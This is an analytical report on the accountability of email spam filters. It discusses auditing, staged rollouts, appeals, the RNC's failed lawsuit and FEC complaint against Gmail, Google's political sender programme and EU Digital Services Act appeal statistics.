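At ten seconds each, checking 3,000 messages takes just over eight hours. Loss of privacy is a bigger problem, and a stranger often can't tell whether the recipient wanted a message. Sampling also fails to protect small groups. If 2% of the sample is in a less common language, that is only 60 messages, and even if the auditor finds no errors among them, the error rate for that language could still be as high as about 5%. The auditor would need a separate, larger sample for that group. The sample also can't include mail that the provider refused before receiving its text.

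### Releasing rules in stages

A provider can limit the damage from a bad rule by trying it on a small share of mailboxes first. Suppose a provider handles a billion wanted messages a day and a new rule wrongly hides 5% of them. The rule would hide 50 million wanted messages on its first day if it applied to every mailbox, but 500,000 if it applied to 1% of them. Engineers can also compare the two groups to see whether people with the new rule move more mail out of their spam folders.

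Gmail phased in enforcement when it tightened its requirements for bulk senders in 2024. According to Organizer, it began by enforcing the rules on a small share of noncompliant mail, so that senders could find and fix problems. From April it rejected some of the mail that broke the rules and gradually increased the proportion. Google stepped up enforcement again in November 2025.

A staged release delays protection: on the first day, a good rule against phishing protects only one reader in 100. This gives providers a reason to release security rules quickly, but the faulty rules at Microsoft and Proofpoint were security rules. A staged release can also miss faults that appear only at full volume, such as the retries that overloaded Gmail's spam checks. It may miss errors that affect small senders as well, because a newsletter with 50 subscribers would probably have none in the 1% group.

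### Asking a person or another filter

A person can check messages that a filter is unsure about. In the earlier table of cutoffs, 675 of every 10,000 messages scored between 90% and 99%, and 25 of them were wanted. If the invented provider's 2 billion daily messages had similar scores, people would have to check about 135 million a day. At ten seconds each, that would take roughly 47,000 people working eight-hour days. Human review is more practical for a law firm or a minister's office, where there are fewer messages and each mistake may do more harm.

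Reviewers never see the errors that a filter makes with high confidence. They may also accept whatever it suggests, as may have happened in the test of the British government's consultation tool. Hiding the filter's answer until the reviewer has decided would make the check more independent, but slower.

A second filter can catch the first one's errors if it uses different evidence and can release messages the first one blocked. Suppose two filters each hide 0.05% of wanted mail, with independent errors. Together they hide about 0.1% of it if either can hide a message, but only one wanted message in 4 million if both must agree. Requiring agreement also lets through more junk, about 2% of it if each filter alone would let through 1%.

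A second filter helps less if it relies on the same blocklist as the first or on a similar model. For the most important messages, a check that doesn't use email is safer. The paralegal who looked at the Florida court's website every three weeks provided this kind of independent check.

### Who can challenge a filter

Owners decide whether to adopt these precautions, and outsiders have few ways to force them to. A bulk sender who thinks Gmail has misjudged its mail can complain through Google's *Sender Contact Form*, but Google decides the appeal as well as making and applying the rules. It compares the request with its own thresholds and may temporarily switch off the signals that sent the mail to spam. After that, the sender has to meet Gmail's standards without further help.

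Gamba and colleagues argue that senders and small mail operators once had more collective influence. As spam in people's inboxes fell, the organised means of challenging filtering rules collapsed, and the public lost much of its say over how filters work. The main industry forum for delivery standards, M3AAWG, restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings, so most senders can't help set the standards that affect them.

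Gamba and colleagues compare spam filters with ad blockers, feeds and automated financial advice, and identify three conditions for organised challenges to last. People must be able to recognise bad decisions without the company's help, apply their own rules using software or servers outside its control, and dispute decisions through a formal procedure.

Ad blockers are their main example of success. Volunteers maintain EasyList, a public set of blocking rules that anyone can copy and change. The blocker uBlock Origin can still use such lists in full on Firefox, and it blocks far more advertising than Chrome's built-in filter. This suggests a filter can work well without central control. Open management has weaknesses too, because wrong entries in EasyList could last for weeks or months.

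Spam is also harder to judge in public than advertising. Anyone who opens a web page can see where its adverts come from, but much of the evidence about spam is in private mailboxes, so the same approach may not work as well for email.

Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside services, which could include a mailbox. Anyone can propose changes to it, and the project publishes its discussions. But the foundation that runs it has a governing board of large companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives user groups no formal standing. Gamba and colleagues recommend representation for users, a way to challenge harmful specifications, and records of agents' actions that outsiders can inspect. For email agents, those records would also need to list the messages the agent considered, because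 a record of actions alone wouldn't include the messages it left out of a briefing.

### The American dispute over Gmail

The Republican campaign committees had more resources than most senders, and they took their complaints about Gmail to a regulator and the courts. In a 2022 complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the Republican National Committee and its two partners argued that filtering Republican mail was an illegal corporate gift to the Democrats. The commissioners rejected the complaint by six votes to none, according to the FEC's public case record, *MUR #7991*.

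Under American election law, a company's help counts as a contribution only if its purpose is to influence an election. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) accepted that Google filtered spam for commercial reasons. The FEC reasoned that the outcome would have been the same even if the North Carolina State study had proved that the filter affected the parties unequally. It also noted that Google had not specifically explained the gap between the parties. The dismissal was therefore based on Google's purpose and did not settle the size or cause of the gap.

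The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Google had sent its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. The RNC also alleged that the problem stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more mail than before (Goldman 2026, *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*). The trial judge dismissed the case, calling the claim of bad faith "pure speculation" (The Philadelphia Inquirer).

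A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026. The Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) gives these reasons:

| The RNC's claim under California law | Why the court rejected it |
|---|---|
| Google broke the duties of a common carrier, a business that carries messages or goods for the public | Filtering is a service to Gmail users, and the RNC wasn't one |
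| Google discriminated against the RNC | The RNC had not used Gmail or tried to |
| Google negligently harmed its fundraising | The RNC showed little certainty about its losses or their link to Google, and a duty of care might deter useful filtering |
| The court should order Google to stop unfair practices | The RNC itself said that the problem had ended |
| Google intentionally interfered with its fundraising | The other claims had failed, so the RNC could point to no separate wrongful act |

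The judges considered whether Google would have broken the law if the RNC's allegations were true, and didn't examine the filter. Their decision sets no binding precedent. Some of their objections depended on the RNC not being a Gmail user. A user could avoid those objections, but would first have to find out that Gmail had hidden an email.

While the appeal was pending, a different regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), became involved. On 28 August 2025, two weeks after the New York Post's story about WinRed, the FTC's chairman wrote to the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In his letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Ferguson (2025) warned that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice and could lead to an investigation. As evidence, he cited press reports, the lawsuit and public comments, including one from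 two Republican campaign committees, but no test by the FTC. Google replied that its filters apply equally regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*.

The FTC's test for unfair practices fits complaints about missing email better than election law does. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC wouldn't have to prove that Google wanted to influence an election, but it would need to know how many wanted messages people lost and how much harm that did. Neither the letter nor the lawsuit established this.

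### A separate route for political mail

Google scheduled its new programme for political senders, the Gmail Verified Sender Program, to start less than two months before the 2026 midterm elections. An earlier version ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. In that trial, participants' mail bypassed the ordinary spam algorithm, and Gmail asked recipients of a sender's first message whether they wanted more. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026) reports that more than 100 committees from both parties took part. Google says the Republican National Committee didn't sign up.

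The new programme is open to candidates, parties and other political committees registered with an election authority. Campaign Verify, a non-profit, checks their identity and web domain. Participants must authenticate their mail, use a network address that no other sender shares, and keep spam reports below 0.3% over 14 days. Spam Resource (2026) calls the authentication and complaint rules acceptable starting points. If a committee breaks the rules, Google can suspend it for seven days or remove it permanently.

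The benefit to participants is less clear. Google says mail from suspended committees goes back to standard spam filtering, which implies that it treats other participants' mail differently. But Mailgun, an email delivery company, points out that Google doesn't say how. News reports that campaigns can "bypass" the filter may therefore overstate the benefit, and nobody outside Google can tell whether a link on a blocklist would still count against a participant.

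Campaigns expect to gain a lot from the programme, which the New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer predicted would help them raise millions of dollars more before the midterms. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) quotes a Republican fundraiser who called the programme "long overdue" and hoped other email providers would follow. A campaign that emails only willing subscribers deserves to reach them, and having its own network address protects it from other senders' bad habits.

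Recipients may get more mail they don't want. Senders stay in the programme as long as fewer than 3,000 recipients in a million report their mail, but most people who dislike a message don't report it. A sender could stay below the limit with almost 6% of its mail unwanted if 5% of those people report it, or almost 30% if only 1% do.

Some Democrats worry about "scam PACs", committees that raise money but spend little of it on campaigns. Checking a committee's identity and domain doesn't show how it spends its donations. Horne (2026) notes in *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* that readers can still block a sender, unsubscribe or report spam. They depend heavily on Google's rules for these options because America's main anti-spam law generally doesn't cover non-commercial political mail, according to CaptainDNS.

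Other senders, such as the gardening newsletter, can't join, even if their readers complain less. NGP VAN, which sells software to campaigns, says charities and advocacy groups don't qualify, whatever their political activity. In *The BIG Gmail Inbox Shift that Nonprofits Newsletter Writers need to Know*, Gudeman (2026) warns charities that their appeals will compete with more political ones, and advises them to write less often and consider dropping people who no longer open their emails. Small campaigns may also struggle to qualify, because many email services send several customers' mail from the same address.

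Google already asks other bulk senders to meet the same 0.3% limit, so the programme gives political committees an advantage that other senders can't get by behaving equally well. On the published terms, campaigns seem more certain to benefit than readers. Google could make access fairer by opening the programme to any sender that passes equivalent checks. It could also bring back the question from the 2022 trial, since the answers showed directly whether people wanted the mail.

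### What European appeals show

European law gives people who post on large platforms more rights than email senders have. Platforms must explain each moderation decision and offer an internal appeal. Users who lose the appeal can go to an independent dispute body. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes the standard reporting rules that took effect in July 2025. The first reports under these rules cover the second half of that year.

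Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up those reports. The largest platforms wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million decisions for which they gave the outcome of an appeal, or 39.1%. The rate for the law's first two years was 30%. The average conceals large differences:

| Service | Appeals, July to December 2025 | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not reported |
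| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |

Like the 30%, these figures depend on who appeals, so they aren't error rates. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 20,000 (2%) of them by mistake. If users appeal 20% of the mistaken removals and 0.6% of the correct ones, and the platform judges every appeal correctly, it reverses 40% of the removals that users appeal. If the platform then makes appealing easier, and users still appeal 20% of the mistaken removals but now appeal 2% of the correct ones, the reversal rate falls to 17% even though the platform makes just as many mistakes.

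A low reversal rate like YouTube's could mean that the platform decides well, receives many hopeless appeals or is unwilling to admit mistakes. Reversals do show that a platform made at least some decisions it wouldn't defend, and that appeals restored millions of posts, accounts and listings. They usually don't test whether the rules were fair. Platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

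Independent bodies handle far fewer cases. Maynard counts 14,989 submissions to them in six months, and 85.5% of the cases they decided went against the platform. That figure probably overstates how often they examined a decision and found it wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how this can happen. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre made about 10,300 decisions:

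| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| The centre reviewed the content and disagreed | 1,714 | 17% |
| The platform didn't supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Platforms lost 88% of the cases, including those decided by default, and 59% of those where the centre could see the content. Even the 59% figure comes from a small, self-selected group of disputes, and it combines posts that platforms removed with posts they left up, so it covers both false positives and false negatives. Decisions took 65 days on average. Platforms don't have to follow them, and the centre lacks consistent data on whether they do.

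EU rules also require something closer to an error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals and describe how they calculated them. Precision is the share of removed items that deserved removal, so a precision of 98% means that 2% of removals were mistakes. Recall is the share of all items deserving removal that the system caught. To calculate recall, a platform also has to find the items the system missed.

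These rights mostly help the person who posted something, while the people who would have read it still don't know what they missed. They rarely help with ordinary ranking, although since March 2026 Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about posts that a platform has deliberately demoted. The rules don't cover email, so they don't entitle a European publisher to a statement of reasons when its newsletter goes to spam.

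### The case against outside control

Rules that help honest senders can also help spammers. If Gmail published its signals and cutoff, a spammer could adjust a message until it scored just below the cutoff. Spammers can already test messages on their own accounts, but they have to guess why one failed. A provider could reduce this risk by showing the details only to auditors and publishing error rates for each type of sender. Telling a sender that DKIM failed is also fairly safe, since a spammer who fixes the problem makes their domain easier to identify.

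Users can abuse appeals too. Maynard reports that in six months YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users from its complaint system for making clearly unfounded complaints. But YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded, so the number may partly reflect how strictly it judges them.

TechFreedom, an American think tank that supported Google in the RNC case, argues that courts can't sensibly second-guess filters that work with probabilities and change constantly. If any sender could sue over any message, providers might let more junk through to avoid lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit also gave weight to the risk of deterring useful filtering. This objection is weaker against a duty to check random samples, because a judge wouldn't have to decide whether a particular email was spam.

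Government pressure is a more serious danger. Officials can influence a filter without proving that it is biased, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong. Kenneth Pennington, the Democratic strategist who predicted a flood of political spam, believes Google created its new programme to placate Republicans. Google says it wanted to give campaigns and users long-term clarity, and the timing fits both explanations.

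A law could limit this danger by requiring providers to measure their errors and let independent auditors check the results, while barring officials from deciding which senders get through. Providers could also publish any request from an official to change a filter, since a request made in a private phone call would otherwise leave no public record. The FTC made Ferguson's letter public, so anyone can compare his accusation with the evidence he cited.
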